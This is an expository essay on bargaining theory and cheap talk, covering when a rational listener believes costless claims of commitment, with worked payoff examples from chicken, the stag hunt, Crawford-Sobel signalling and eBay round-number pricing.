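# Costless claims of irrevocable commitment: when a rational counterpart believes them and when it does not

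## Commitment, claims of commitment, and costless talk

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a real restriction on a party's own later choices that the party cannot undo when it matters. Economists have studied such restrictions since the 1950s because they can benefit the party bound by them. A negotiator who truly cannot back down leaves the other side to choose between conceding and letting the negotiation collapse, and a sensible counterpart will often concede. But this gives negotiators a reason to say "I cannot back down" whether or not it is true, so the counterpart has to decide how much to believe a costless claim that comes with no proof.

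The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked which driver backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Suppose one truck's reverse gear has failed. Its driver is bound, meaning that he cannot back up, whether or not anybody else knows it. He can show that he is bound by letting the other driver try the lever. If he merely shouts that his reverse gear has failed, a driver with a working gearbox could have shouted the same thing. People use the word "commitment" for the broken gear, the demonstration and the shout. Strictly, only the broken gear is a commitment. The shout is a bare claim, a statement that one is committed, made without cost or proof. The driver who shouts is the speaker, and the driver who must decide whether to give way is the listener. A bound speaker cannot back down, while a flexible speaker can, and would if the listener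 stood firm.

### How fewer options can win more

Schelling argued that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school. He then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

His main illustration is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to persuade the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. True statements are generally easier to prove than false ones, so Schelling's advice to the buyer is to make it true. The buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. From then on a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, and he really would walk away. He has made one of his own options worse and he gains by it, because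 the seller, once he has seen the contract, can only take $16,000 or keep the house. (Schelling allows that an enraged seller might keep it out of spite.)

The bet's effect depends largely on its being irrevocable. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he gains by accepting a modest sum from the seller to release the buyer. The buyer can then pay more, the seller knows this, and bargaining resumes. Schelling's other cases rely on restrictions that are harder to lift. Union leaders stir up their members until the leaders would lose their posts by accepting a lower wage. A government negotiates under a statute that the legislature will not reconvene in time to change. A driver speeds up until he can no longer stop. In each case the other party has the last chance to avoid the damage and has to take it.

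The other side has to know about a commitment for it to work. Schelling argues that a commitment the other side has not noticed gives up flexibility needlessly, and that one noticed too late may be disastrous. He imagines two people bargaining by letter in a society where signing a certain formula binds the signer absolutely. Either may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if both do, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. A party who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, provided the other side knows this, because news of a rival commitment cannot deter him from making his own.

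In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated binding oneself and communicating that commitment as two separate acts. Binding oneself changes one's incentives, and communicating it is in effect a warning that they have already changed. The warning needs evidence. For example, a man can prove that he has a loaded gun by showing it, but not just by saying so.

An announcement can, however, be a commitment in itself. A buyer who announces his limit so publicly that paying more would ruin his reputation as a bargainer has changed his own payoffs. For this reason Schelling counts enforceable threats and promises as moves rather than mere talk. In the essay he also imagines a cult whose members regard "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everybody knows who belongs. A member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has made a final offer, while an outsider who names a figure is only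 bargaining. If membership were not publicly known, an outsider could say "cross my heart" too, and the listener could not tell whether the speaker was committed. Someone who hears a bare claim of commitment is in the same position. Occasions for such claims are common because, as Schelling remarks, neither persons nor nations have any simple and universal way of committing themselves.

### Cheap talk, types and beliefs

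Economists call the outsider's words cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, kept the definition. Costless means that sending the message does not in itself change anyone's payoff, nonbinding means that the speaker can still act against it, and nonverifiable means that nobody can check it.

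Costless talk can change what happens even though it leaves every payoff as it was, and Farrell and Rabin think the view that it can never matter is a verbal confusion. In their example, a firm called Rayco must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco does not and thinks the two equally likely. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to Rayco. A mismatch is worth nothing to either. If Rayco had to guess, it would choose the undemanding job, which would bring it an average return of 1.5, against 0.5 for the demanding one. But Sally can simply tell Rayco her ability, and Rayco can believe her because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too.

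A player's type is whatever she privately knows about herself that bears on the game. Sally's type is her ability. A prior is the probability the listener assigns to each type before anyone speaks, and Rayco's prior is even odds. In a standoff, the speaker's type is either bound or flexible, and the prior is the listener's probability that the speaker is bound.

A rational listener who hears a message revises the prior by Bayes's rule, which weighs each type by how often it would send that message. Write *p* for the prior, *b* for the share of bound speakers who would claim to be bound, and *f* for the share of flexible speakers who would claim the same. After the claim, the probability that the speaker is bound is

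*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that one speaker in ten is bound, that every bound speaker makes the claim, and that half of the flexible ones do. The claim then raises the listener's probability that the speaker is bound from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. The probability rises because bound speakers make the claim more often than flexible ones (*b* > *f*). When both types say the same thing, which economists call pooling, *b* equals *f* and the claim doesn't change the probability.

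How often each type would make the claim depends in turn on how the speaker expects the listener to respond, so we have to work out both together by finding an equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of a strategy for each player such that each player's strategy maximizes his own expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for the others. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to depart from it. When players have private types, the listener's beliefs must also follow by Bayes's rule from the strategies the speakers actually use. A game may have several equilibria, and the definition alone does not determine which one people will play.

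Most of these tools were developed after Schelling's book, and Myerson credits the book with prompting some of them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten both read it. Harsanyi went on to work out equilibrium for games in which players lack information about one another, and Selten did the same for games that unfold in stages. Myerson also describes a problem with threats that applies directly to standoffs. If a threat is valuable only for its influence on the other player, there is no general reason to expect anyone to carry it out after that player has acted.

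### The standoff example

The truck example is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each side either holds or yields. The table lists the speaker's payoff first and the listener's second.

| | Listener yields | Listener holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Speaker holds** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

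Each side does best by holding while the other yields, and both do worst in a collision. If they choose simultaneously and each is free to hold or yield, there are two equilibria in which one holds and the other yields, and the payoffs favor neither equilibrium over the other. In a third equilibrium, each side holds with probability 2/3. They then collide with probability 4/9, and each averages 5/3, compared with the 3 each would get if both yielded.

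The standoff example uses these payoffs, but the players move in sequence. First the speaker, who knows whether he is bound or flexible, says something. The listener then yields or holds. Finally, a bound speaker holds whatever has happened, while a flexible speaker chooses the reply that gives him the highest payoff.

One solves such a game from the end. If the listener has yielded, a flexible speaker compares 5 for holding with 3 for yielding, and holds. If the listener has held, he compares 0 for holding with 1 for yielding, and yields. So a listener who yields gets 1 from either type of speaker. (The outcome 3, 3 never occurs in this order of play, since a flexible speaker takes advantage of a listener who has already given way.) A listener who holds gets 5 if the speaker is flexible and 0 if he is bound. With *q* for the probability that the speaker is bound, as the listener sees it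 after the talk, holding is worth 5(1 − *q*) on average and yielding is worth 1. The listener does better to yield when

1 > 5(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.8.

This figure of 0.8 is the yield threshold. It is high enough that a listener who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the speaker is bound should still hold, since holding brings 2 on average and yielding brings 1. If the prior probability that the speaker is bound is 0.1 and every bound speaker makes the claim, hearing it raises the listener's belief above the threshold only if fewer than one in 36 flexible speakers makes it too.

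The threshold depends on the payoffs. It equals the listener's gain from winning instead of yielding, divided by the difference between winning and colliding, which here is (5 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.8. If the listener's payoff from a collision were −15 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to 4/20, or 0.2, and a fairly modest suspicion that the speaker was bound would be enough to make the listener yield. Two listeners with different payoffs may therefore reasonably respond differently to the same words from the same speaker.

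The speaker's own payoffs do not appear in the formula and matter only because they determine what a flexible speaker will do at the end. Schelling made a closely related point against Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had held that a threat is plausible only when it would hurt the threatened party more than the one who makes it. In his view, plausibility depends on whether the listener believes the speaker would have to carry out the threat, not on which side it would hurt more.

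The same numbers illustrate Schelling's argument about binding oneself. A flexible speaker whom the listener does not believe gets 1. If he could bind himself and show it, the listener would yield and he would get 5. If he bound himself but failed to show it, the listener would hold and he would get 0, less than if he had stayed flexible. Schelling describes a commitment as a visible and irreversible reduction of some of one's own payoffs, and here a small reduction is enough, without a broken gearbox. A penalty of 2 points for yielding would lower the speaker's payoff from 1 to −1. That is less than the 0 he gets from a collision, so he would actually hold. If the listener sees this and yields, the speaker never incurs the penalty.

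### The battle of the sexes

Chicken is easily confused with the battle of the sexes, another game of partly opposed interests. Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight. Pat's payoff is listed first.

| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat: fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both games have two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. The players disagree about which is better, and whoever can commit first gets the one he prefers. In the battle of the sexes, talk helps the players coordinate but does not remove the conflict. Farrell studied firms deciding whether to enter an industry with room for only one, where the payoffs have this form. He showed that cheap talk helps the firms coordinate partially, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

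The difference is whether a player can gain by misleading the other. If Pat intends to go to the fight, Pat gains nothing by making Chris expect the opera, since Chris would then go to the opera and Pat would be alone at the fight, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1. In chicken with simultaneous moves, a driver who intends to yield still wants the other to think he will hold, because the other driver would then yield too and the first driver would get 3 instead of 1. In the standoff example, where the speaker moves last, a flexible speaker whose claim succeeds does even better, getting the whole 5.

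## Why costless claims carry no weight when every speaker gains by making them

In the standoff example, bound and flexible speakers both want the listener to yield, so both will say whatever is most likely to achieve that. A costless claim to be bound therefore cannot change what a rational listener does in this game.

### The pooling result

The proof is short and does not depend on which words the speaker has available. Let *y* be the probability that the listener yields after hearing a particular message. A flexible speaker who sends that message expects

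5*y* + 1(1 − *y*) = 1 + 4*y*,

and a bound speaker, who gets nothing from a collision, expects 5*y*. Both figures rise with *y*. In equilibrium, then, neither type sends a message if some other message would make the listener likelier to yield. Every message that speakers actually use must therefore lead the listener to yield with the same probability.

We can find that probability from the listener's beliefs after each message, which must average out to the prior when weighted by how often speakers send each message. The beliefs therefore cannot all lie above the prior or all below it. Suppose the prior is 0.2. After at least one message in use, the listener thinks the probability that the speaker is bound is 0.2 or less. This is below the yield threshold of 0.8, so the listener holds. Because the listener must respond in the same way to every message in use, the listener holds after all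 of them. If the prior is 0.9, at least one message leaves the listener's belief at 0.9 or higher, so by the same reasoning the listener always yields. The argument works for any prior except exactly 0.8, where the listener is indifferent.

When the prior probability that the speaker is bound is 0.2, holding is worth 4 to the listener and yielding is worth 1, so the listener holds. A bound speaker who truthfully says he is bound still ends up in a collision. When the prior is 0.9, holding is worth only 0.5, so the listener yields. A speaker who claimed to be bound may think the claim worked, but the listener would have yielded even if the speaker had said nothing.

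In the simplest equilibrium everybody claims to be bound, and the listener learns nothing. In others the claim carries some information but doesn't change what the listener does. Suppose his prior that a speaker is bound is 0.2, and only half of the flexible speakers make the claim along with the bound ones. Hearing it raises his belief to 1/3, which is too low to make him yield, so no speaker has a reason to change what he says. If so few flexible speakers made the claim that the listener yielded to it, the rest would start making it too. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), the political scientist Robert Trager calls a signal influential, rather than merely informative, if it makes the other side more likely to give way. In the standoff example a bare claim can be informative but never influential.

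The same argument covers any game in which the listener has two options and every speaker prefers the same one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, lists such games and games of pure conflict among the cases where talk achieves nothing. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, proved that talk also does not help when one seller and one buyer haggle over the price of one good, even though the seller can choose among many prices. The proof assumes that each side's private information concerns only its own cost or value.

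In one of their examples, the good is worth $100 to the buyer with probability 0.05, $50 with probability 0.30 and $10 with probability 0.65. It costs the seller $40 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Without talk, she charges $50 whatever her cost. Now the buyer proposes a code in which he says "A" if the good is worth $100 or $10 to him and "B" if it is worth $50. After "A", the seller's best price is $100 if her cost is $40 and $10 if her cost is zero. After "B", her best price is $50 at either cost. If the buyer kept to this code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70.

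The code fails even though both would be better off if it worked. A buyer who values the good at $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and expects to gain $24 by saying "A". The seller foresees this and ignores what he says. The theorem allows any finite number of messages and rounds of talk. For every equilibrium with talk, there is another in which the messages convey nothing and every type of buyer and seller expects the same payoff.

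### Babbling and plain language

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages are unrelated to the truth and the listener ignores them. Because the listener ignores the messages, the speaker may as well say anything, and when the speaker does so, the listener is right to ignore it.

This holds even for Sally and Rayco, who have no conflict over which job she should get. Rayco could treat "my ability is high" as noise and give her the undemanding job, which it would choose if it had no information from her. Farrell and Rabin consider that equilibrium absurd. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Rayco knows what "my ability is high" means, and Sally has no reason to say it falsely.

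It can be reasonable to ignore someone who says "I cannot back down" if they would gain by saying it whether or not it were true. Farrell and Rabin's second version of the example shows why. The demanding job is now better paid, and Sally wants it whatever her ability. With low ability she gets 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one, while Rayco's payoffs are as before. A low-ability Sally will therefore say that her ability is high. Rayco understands her but does not believe her, and gives her the undemanding job.

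Farrell and Rabin accept that cheap talk can fail because the listener doesn't believe it, but not because the listener doesn't understand it. They call this the rich-language assumption. It rules out babbling in the first version of the example but not in the second, which the standoff resembles. A bound speaker and a flexible one want to be thought bound for the same reason. Farrell and Rabin call a type self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe he is of that type only when it is true, and neither type here meets that condition. So the listener can take the words "I cannot back down" in their plain sense and still have no reason to act on them.

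### Vague statements about how far one can go

Sally's two cases are extremes. Schelling remarked in 1960 that talk works differently when interests coincide than when they are opposed, and according to Wolitzky, thinking about the cases in between led to the standard model of cheap talk. In that model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the speaker privately knows a number and the listener chooses an action. Both want the action to suit the number, but the speaker prefers a somewhat higher action than the listener does.

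Suppose a job will take a contractor between 0 and 60 days, with every length equally likely. Only the contractor knows how long it will take. The client sets the deadline and wants it to match the job exactly, because a shorter one would spoil the work and a longer one would hold up everything else. The contractor wants three days more than the job takes, but not much more, because his crew would stand idle. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual deadline and the one it wants. On a scale where 60 days equals 1, the contractor's bias *b* is 1/20. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

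The contractor cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the client took his figures at face value, a contractor who needed 20 days would say 23, and if she subtracted three days to correct for this, he would say 26. Farrell and Rabin point out that this problem rules out only precise claims. If the client interprets what he says only as "short", "medium" or "long", the smallest exaggeration available may be larger than he wants to make.

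We can work out where the boundaries between such statements must lie. When the client learns only that the job falls in a certain interval, her best deadline is the midpoint. A contractor whose job falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side of it, because otherwise some contractors near the boundary would do better by making the other statement. The deadline he wants is *b* above the boundary, so that point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. For three successive cut points *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂,

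*t*₁ + *b* = ½[(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2],

which rearranges to

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 when *b* is 1/20. At most three intervals fit, because with four, the second, third and fourth would exceed the first by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, more than the scale's length of 1. If the first of three intervals has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* is about 0.133 and the cut points are about 0.133 and 0.467.

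"Short" means the job needs up to 8 days, "medium" means 8 to 28, and "long" means 28 to 60. The client sets a deadline of 4 days after hearing "short", 18 after "medium" and 44 after "long". A contractor who needs 7 days would like 10. A 4-day deadline is closer to that than an 18-day one, so he honestly says "short". The client's root-mean-square error falls from about 17 days without talk to under 8 with it.

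The statements get vaguer in the direction the speaker is tempted to exaggerate, so "short" covers 8 days and "long" covers 32. A listener who hears that someone has very little room to move should expect the claim to cover a wide range of cases. A larger bias leaves fewer credible statements. If the contractor wanted only one extra day, five statements could be credible, but if he wanted 15 or more, none would be. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions, and that, under some further conditions, the listener does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar.

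The contractor's case also has equilibria with two statements and with one, and the one-statement equilibrium is babbling. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives a reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. He adds a second channel on which misreporting lowers the speaker's payoff, and restricts what the listener may infer from an unexpected report. However small the loss, these changes eliminate babbling unless it was the only equilibrium to begin with, and in the uniform-quadratic case they leave only the most informative equilibrium.

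None of this makes a costless claim credible in the standoff example. The contractor stops exaggerating because a deadline can be too long for him, but a speaker in a standoff has no similar reason to stop, since he always wants the listener to be more willing to yield.

A speaker who always wants more may still be believed about something else. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer with one car, red or blue, that cost her $30. Half the buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for a car in their preferred color and $46 for the other. The rest would pay $40, but only for their preferred color. If buyers say nothing, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts. If a buyer says which color he prefers before he learns which one she has, she charges $40 if the car is that color and $46 if it is not. Her expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected gain rises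 from $0.50 to $2. A buyer gains nothing by naming the wrong color, since that would only move the discount to the car he likes less.

By similar reasoning, a negotiator who would welcome concessions on both price and delivery might credibly say which matters more to him. Wolitzky has a reservation about equilibria of this sort in which the speaker's preferences do not depend on what he knows. The speaker is then exactly indifferent between his messages, so any slight private preference for one response over another could determine what he says instead of the truth.

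### A believable claim that brings no concession

Suppose the listener in the standoff example can also leave, perhaps to deal with someone else. Leaving gives the speaker 0.5 and the listener 2. The listener no longer has a reason to yield, because yielding gives only 1. Holding gives an expected 5(1 − *q*), where *q* is again the probability that the speaker is bound, so the listener leaves if *q* is above 0.6 and holds if it is below. If the listener believes what the speaker says, the speaker's payoffs are as follows.

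| | Claims to be bound (listener leaves) | Makes no claim (listener holds) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bound speaker** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Flexible speaker** | 0.5 | 1 |

A bound speaker makes the claim because he would rather lose the deal and get 0.5 than collide and get 0. A flexible speaker keeps quiet because he would rather yield and get 1 than lose the deal. Since only bound speakers make the claim, the listener is right to believe it. With a prior of 0.2, the listener's expected payoff rises from 4 without talk to 4.4. The claim does not win the bound speaker a concession, however. If it did, flexible speakers would make it too, because a concession would give them 5.

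This case also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the claim, but here Farrell and Rabin's objection applies fully. Each type of speaker wants the listener to know his type, so a listener who ignored the claim would be making the same mistake as Rayco.

The result depends on the speaker's payoff when the counterpart leaves. If that payoff were 1.5, flexible speakers would also make the claim, and pooling would return. If it were −1, a bound speaker would prefer the collision and would hide that he was bound.

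An honest claim can bring concessions if the speaker does not know whether the listener is able to leave. Suppose that six listeners in ten can leave, that the rest can only yield or hold, and that leaving now gives the speaker −3. A speaker whom the listener believes gets 5 with probability 0.4 and −3 with probability 0.6, or 0.2 on average. By keeping quiet, a bound speaker gets 0 and a flexible speaker gets 1, so only bound speakers make the claim, and four listeners in ten yield to it. With these payoffs, if fewer than half the listeners could leave, flexible speakers would also make the claim, and if more than five in eight could, bound speakers would stop making it.

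### Veto threats and private diplomacy

Trager's model of threats between states relies on a similar risk. Besides conceding or standing firm, a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first. Trager proves that if such preparations make no difference, no equilibrium in pure strategies (in which no one randomizes) contains an influential threat, for much the same reason as in the standoff. If they make a difference, a state that cares little about the issue may prefer not to provoke them by making a threat.

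In his worked case, the threatened state at first sees a 14 percent chance that the other side would fight over the issue. Only 46 percent of potential threateners make a threat, because 34 percent of threatened states would respond by preparing for war and attacking. A threat therefore raises the threatened state's estimate to 31 percent, while silence lowers it to zero. The threatened state backs down 66 percent of the time after a threat and never without one.

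More than two thirds of those who threaten in this example would not fight an unprepared opponent that defied them. Their threats work because the states that back down would suffer badly in an unprepared war. Applying the formula from the standoff example to Trager's numbers gives these states a yield threshold between about 0.21 and 0.25, so the threat only has to raise their belief from 0.14 to above that threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, a belief of 0.31 would not make them yield.

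Trager's main historical case dates from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The answer was costless and put nothing at stake publicly, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager argues that Russia believed the answer because it might have driven Russia into an alliance with France, and Germany would not have taken that risk over something it cared little about. Concern for its reputation could also have made Germany's word credible, though Trager thinks the wording was too noncommittal for that.

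The model also has equilibria in which a state that would fight conceals it. Trager gives the example of Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defenses instead of halting construction. This matches the version of the standoff in which leaving gives the speaker −1 and a bound speaker keeps quiet.

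In domestic politics, costless talk can be informative because some speakers like what the listener already wants to do. Matthews (1989), in *Veto Threats*, modeled a proposer, such as a legislature, that does not know the preferences of a chooser who can veto its proposal. The chooser speaks first. In the only kind of equilibrium where talk affects the proposal, he tells the proposer which of two groups he belongs to, and the proposer then proposes either its favorite option or a compromise. Choosers who prefer the proposer's favorite to the compromise have no reason to threaten a veto, so a threat gives the proposer some information about the chooser's preferences. That information is imprecise, and some choosers who extract a compromise find even that unacceptable. Matthews notes the irony that the compromise is the only proposal a chooser ever vetoes.

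### Price against the chance of a sale

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that talk can also matter between a buyer and a seller. Later work built on the same idea, which Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, illustrate with the sentence "forty-two dollars and not a penny less". If saying this brought a better price and had no drawback, every seller would say it and buyers would ignore it. A seller can therefore credibly appear strong only if other sellers have a reason to appear weak. In these models, a seller who seems willing to compromise gets a lower price but is more likely to make a sale, which is worthwhile for sellers who would accept little or are in a hurry.

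A similar trade-off limits what bidders can convey before an auction. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026) models bidders who speak privately to a seller before she either holds an auction or takes an outside offer. The bidders want the auction, but they do not want to reveal so much that she raises the price. In the symmetric equilibria Yan studies, each bidder in effect tells her only whether his valuation is above a threshold, and she holds the auction only if both say it is.

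Backus and colleagues looked for this trade-off on eBay, where sellers can invite buyers to make offers below the asking price. They suspected that buyers take an asking price in round hundreds as a sign that the seller is ready to come down, and a more precise figure nearby as a sign that the seller is not. In the 2016 version of the study, they used about 10.5 million listings of collectibles from 2012 and 2013, with asking prices between $50 and $550. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell.

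Sellers who used round numbers were more likely to accept a given offer, and when they refused one, they made less aggressive counteroffers. But round-number items may also have been worse in ways that buyers could see and the researchers could not. To check this, the researchers used British listings that also appeared on the American site. eBay converted the prices to dollars there, so British buyers saw a round price and American buyers saw a precise one for the same item. The comparison indicated that roundness itself had an effect, provided that buyers in both countries saw the same qualities in the goods.

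An asking price is not cheap talk, since a buyer can accept it. The researchers treat only its roundness as talk, because a seller who chooses $200 could have chosen a precise figure close by at practically no cost. They did not analyze the written messages that buyers could attach to their offers. The study therefore shows that sellers can convey firmness without proof through a convention about numbers, but make fewer sales when they do. A seller who writes "not a penny less" may face the same trade-off if buyers who believe it go elsewhere. If they have nowhere else to go, he is back in the original standoff.

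## Two tests of a stated intention

A negotiator can claim a fact, "I am bound", or state a plan, "I will hold". A listener's belief cannot make a flexible speaker bound, but it can sometimes make a stated plan come true. If the listener yields because he expects the speaker to hold, holding may become the speaker's best choice. A stated plan can therefore have a source of credibility that a claimed fact lacks, though economists disagree about how much credibility this adds.

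### Self-committing and self-signaling plans

Farrell argued in 1988 that a listener should believe a stated plan if the speaker would want to carry it out when expecting the listener to believe it and respond accordingly. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-committing. The planned action and the listener's best reply to it then form a Nash equilibrium.

Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the statement must also be self-signaling. We saw this condition earlier with Sally, who wanted her employer to think her ability was high only if it was. A stated plan is self-signaling if a speaker who intended to do something else would not want the listener to believe it.

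Aumann used a version of the stag hunt that separates the two conditions. Artemis and Calliope must each decide whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the statement is self-committing. But suppose Artemis plans to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag, leaving her all the rabbits, and 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too. She still wants Calliope to believe that she will hunt stag, so the statement is not self-signaling. Artemis could easily plan to hunt rabbits, because stag is her better choice only if she thinks the probability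 that Calliope will hunt stag is above 7/8.

The next table gives the same comparisons for the battle of the sexes and for chicken with the standoff payoffs, where both drivers now choose at the same time. All figures are the speaker's payoffs.

| Statement | Listener believes it: speaker keeps to it / breaks it | Speaker plans the opposite: listener believes the statement / expects the truth |
|---|---|---|
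| **Stag hunt:** "I will hunt stag" | 9 / 8 | 8 / 7 |
| **Battle of the sexes:** Pat says "I am going to the opera" | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| **Chicken:** "I will hold" | 5 / 3 | 3 / 1 |

All three statements are self-committing, but only Pat's is self-signaling. A player can gain by misleading the other in chicken but not in the battle of the sexes.

Some promises fail both tests. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, but a partner who slacks while the other works gets 8. A partner who says "I will work hard" would do better to slack if the other believed it, and would want to be believed whether or not they planned to work.

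The order of moves matters for "I will hold". In the original standoff example, the speaker acts after the listener, and a flexible speaker yields if the listener has held, whatever the speaker said beforehand. The listener's belief gives the speaker no reason to hold in that case, which is the only one that worries the listener. "I will hold whatever you do" is therefore a claim to be bound, and the pooling argument applies to it.

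### Does a self-committing statement help?

To see Aumann's doubt about the stag hunt, suppose Artemis expects Calliope to ignore her. Artemis will then hunt rabbits, but she may as well say "stag" in case Calliope listens after all. If Calliope understands this, the message gives her no reason to change her mind. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to choose stag, and laboratory subjects do coordinate better after such messages.

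In *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo (2007) examines the dispute by assuming that the players share a language and both know they do. The listener may ignore a message or take it literally, but never takes it to mean its opposite. Lo then removes, round by round, every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

In the battle of the sexes, Pat gets the opera under this procedure. If Pat plans to go to the fight, saying "opera" can only send Chris to the wrong place, so Pat will announce the real plan. Chris then does best to take the message literally, and Pat, knowing this, says "opera" and goes there. In the stag hunt, a hunter does at least as well by saying "stag" whatever she plans to hunt, so the procedure eliminates the message "rabbits". Everybody says "stag", and every combination of choices is still possible when the procedure stops.

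Lo proves that the same happens whenever every plan is self-committing and the speaker ranks the listener's actions the same way whatever she does herself. Chicken with the standoff payoffs meets both conditions, so even a collision remains possible after "I will hold". This supports Aumann only in part, because talk cannot guarantee coordination in these games but may still help often.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, get a stronger negative result by supposing that some speakers really will not do what the listener hopes. Two firms must each decide whether to invest in new technology. An investment returns 100 only if both firms invest. Investing costs the listener 90. It costs the speaker 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the speaker knows which. A high-cost speaker will not invest whatever the listener does, so he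 is in effect bound. Each firm also receives an amount *x*, which may be negative, if the other invests.

Without talk, the listener's expected gain from investing is at most (4/5 × 10) − (1/5 × 90) = −10, so neither firm invests. When the speaker can talk and *x* is −1, a high-cost speaker admits that his costs are high, because he would lose 1 if the listener invested. The listener can therefore believe a speaker who reports low costs, and both invest and get 9 each. When *x* is +1, a high-cost speaker would gain 1 from the listener's investment, so he too says that his costs are low. The listener learns nothing and neither firm invests, even though investing together would now bring each of them 11 instead of 9.

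Baliga and Morris prove that talk by one side never changes what the listener does if the listener has two actions and every type of speaker wants him to take the same one, whatever the speaker plans to do. This extends the pooling result to games in which the speaker and listener act at the same time. If the listener has three actions, talk can sometimes have an effect, though they call such communication very fragile. The share of bound speakers also matters. Lo notes that if fewer than one speaker in ten had high costs, both firms could invest in equilibrium even with *x* at +1. But they could do so without talking, since the listener would already be confident enough to take the risk.

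### Players who reason only a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, come closer to Farrell's view by dropping the assumption that players are fully rational and know this about each other. Their model describes people new to a game. A zero-step player chooses at random and truthfully announces the choice. A one-step player assumes the other is a zero-step player, a two-step player assumes the other is a one-step player, and so on. Players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying.

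In the stag hunt, a one-step speaker expects the listener to choose at random, regardless of the message. Her expected payoff is 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits, so she hunts rabbits and says so. A one-step listener believes the message. A two-step speaker expects to be believed, so she says "stag" and hunts it. A two-step listener who hears "stag" takes it for the honest announcement of a zero-step player and joins the hunt. With talk, both players therefore hunt the stag if each reasons at least two steps ahead, whereas without talk everyone who reasons at all hunts rabbits.

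The same rules favor the speaker in chicken. With the standoff payoffs, a one-step speaker expects 2.5 from holding and 2 from yielding, so he announces that he will hold and does so. A speaker who reasons further makes the same announcement because he expects the listener to believe it. Listeners who reason at least one step yield.

Ellingsen and Östling report that without the slight preference for truth, talk has no effect in their model. The listener's trust also comes from believing that the speaker is simpler than he is. The model may explain why a novice gives way to "I will hold", but it does not give a fully rational listener a reason to do so.

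### Adding "and I cannot change my mind"

Schlag and Vida (2013) report in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria* that Farrell answered Aumann by saying that everything depends on when the speaker talks. If Artemis has already made her choice, her words can only influence Calliope, and Farrell agreed that they are useless. If she has not chosen yet, she can say "stag", expect Calliope to believe her, and then have good reason to hunt stag.

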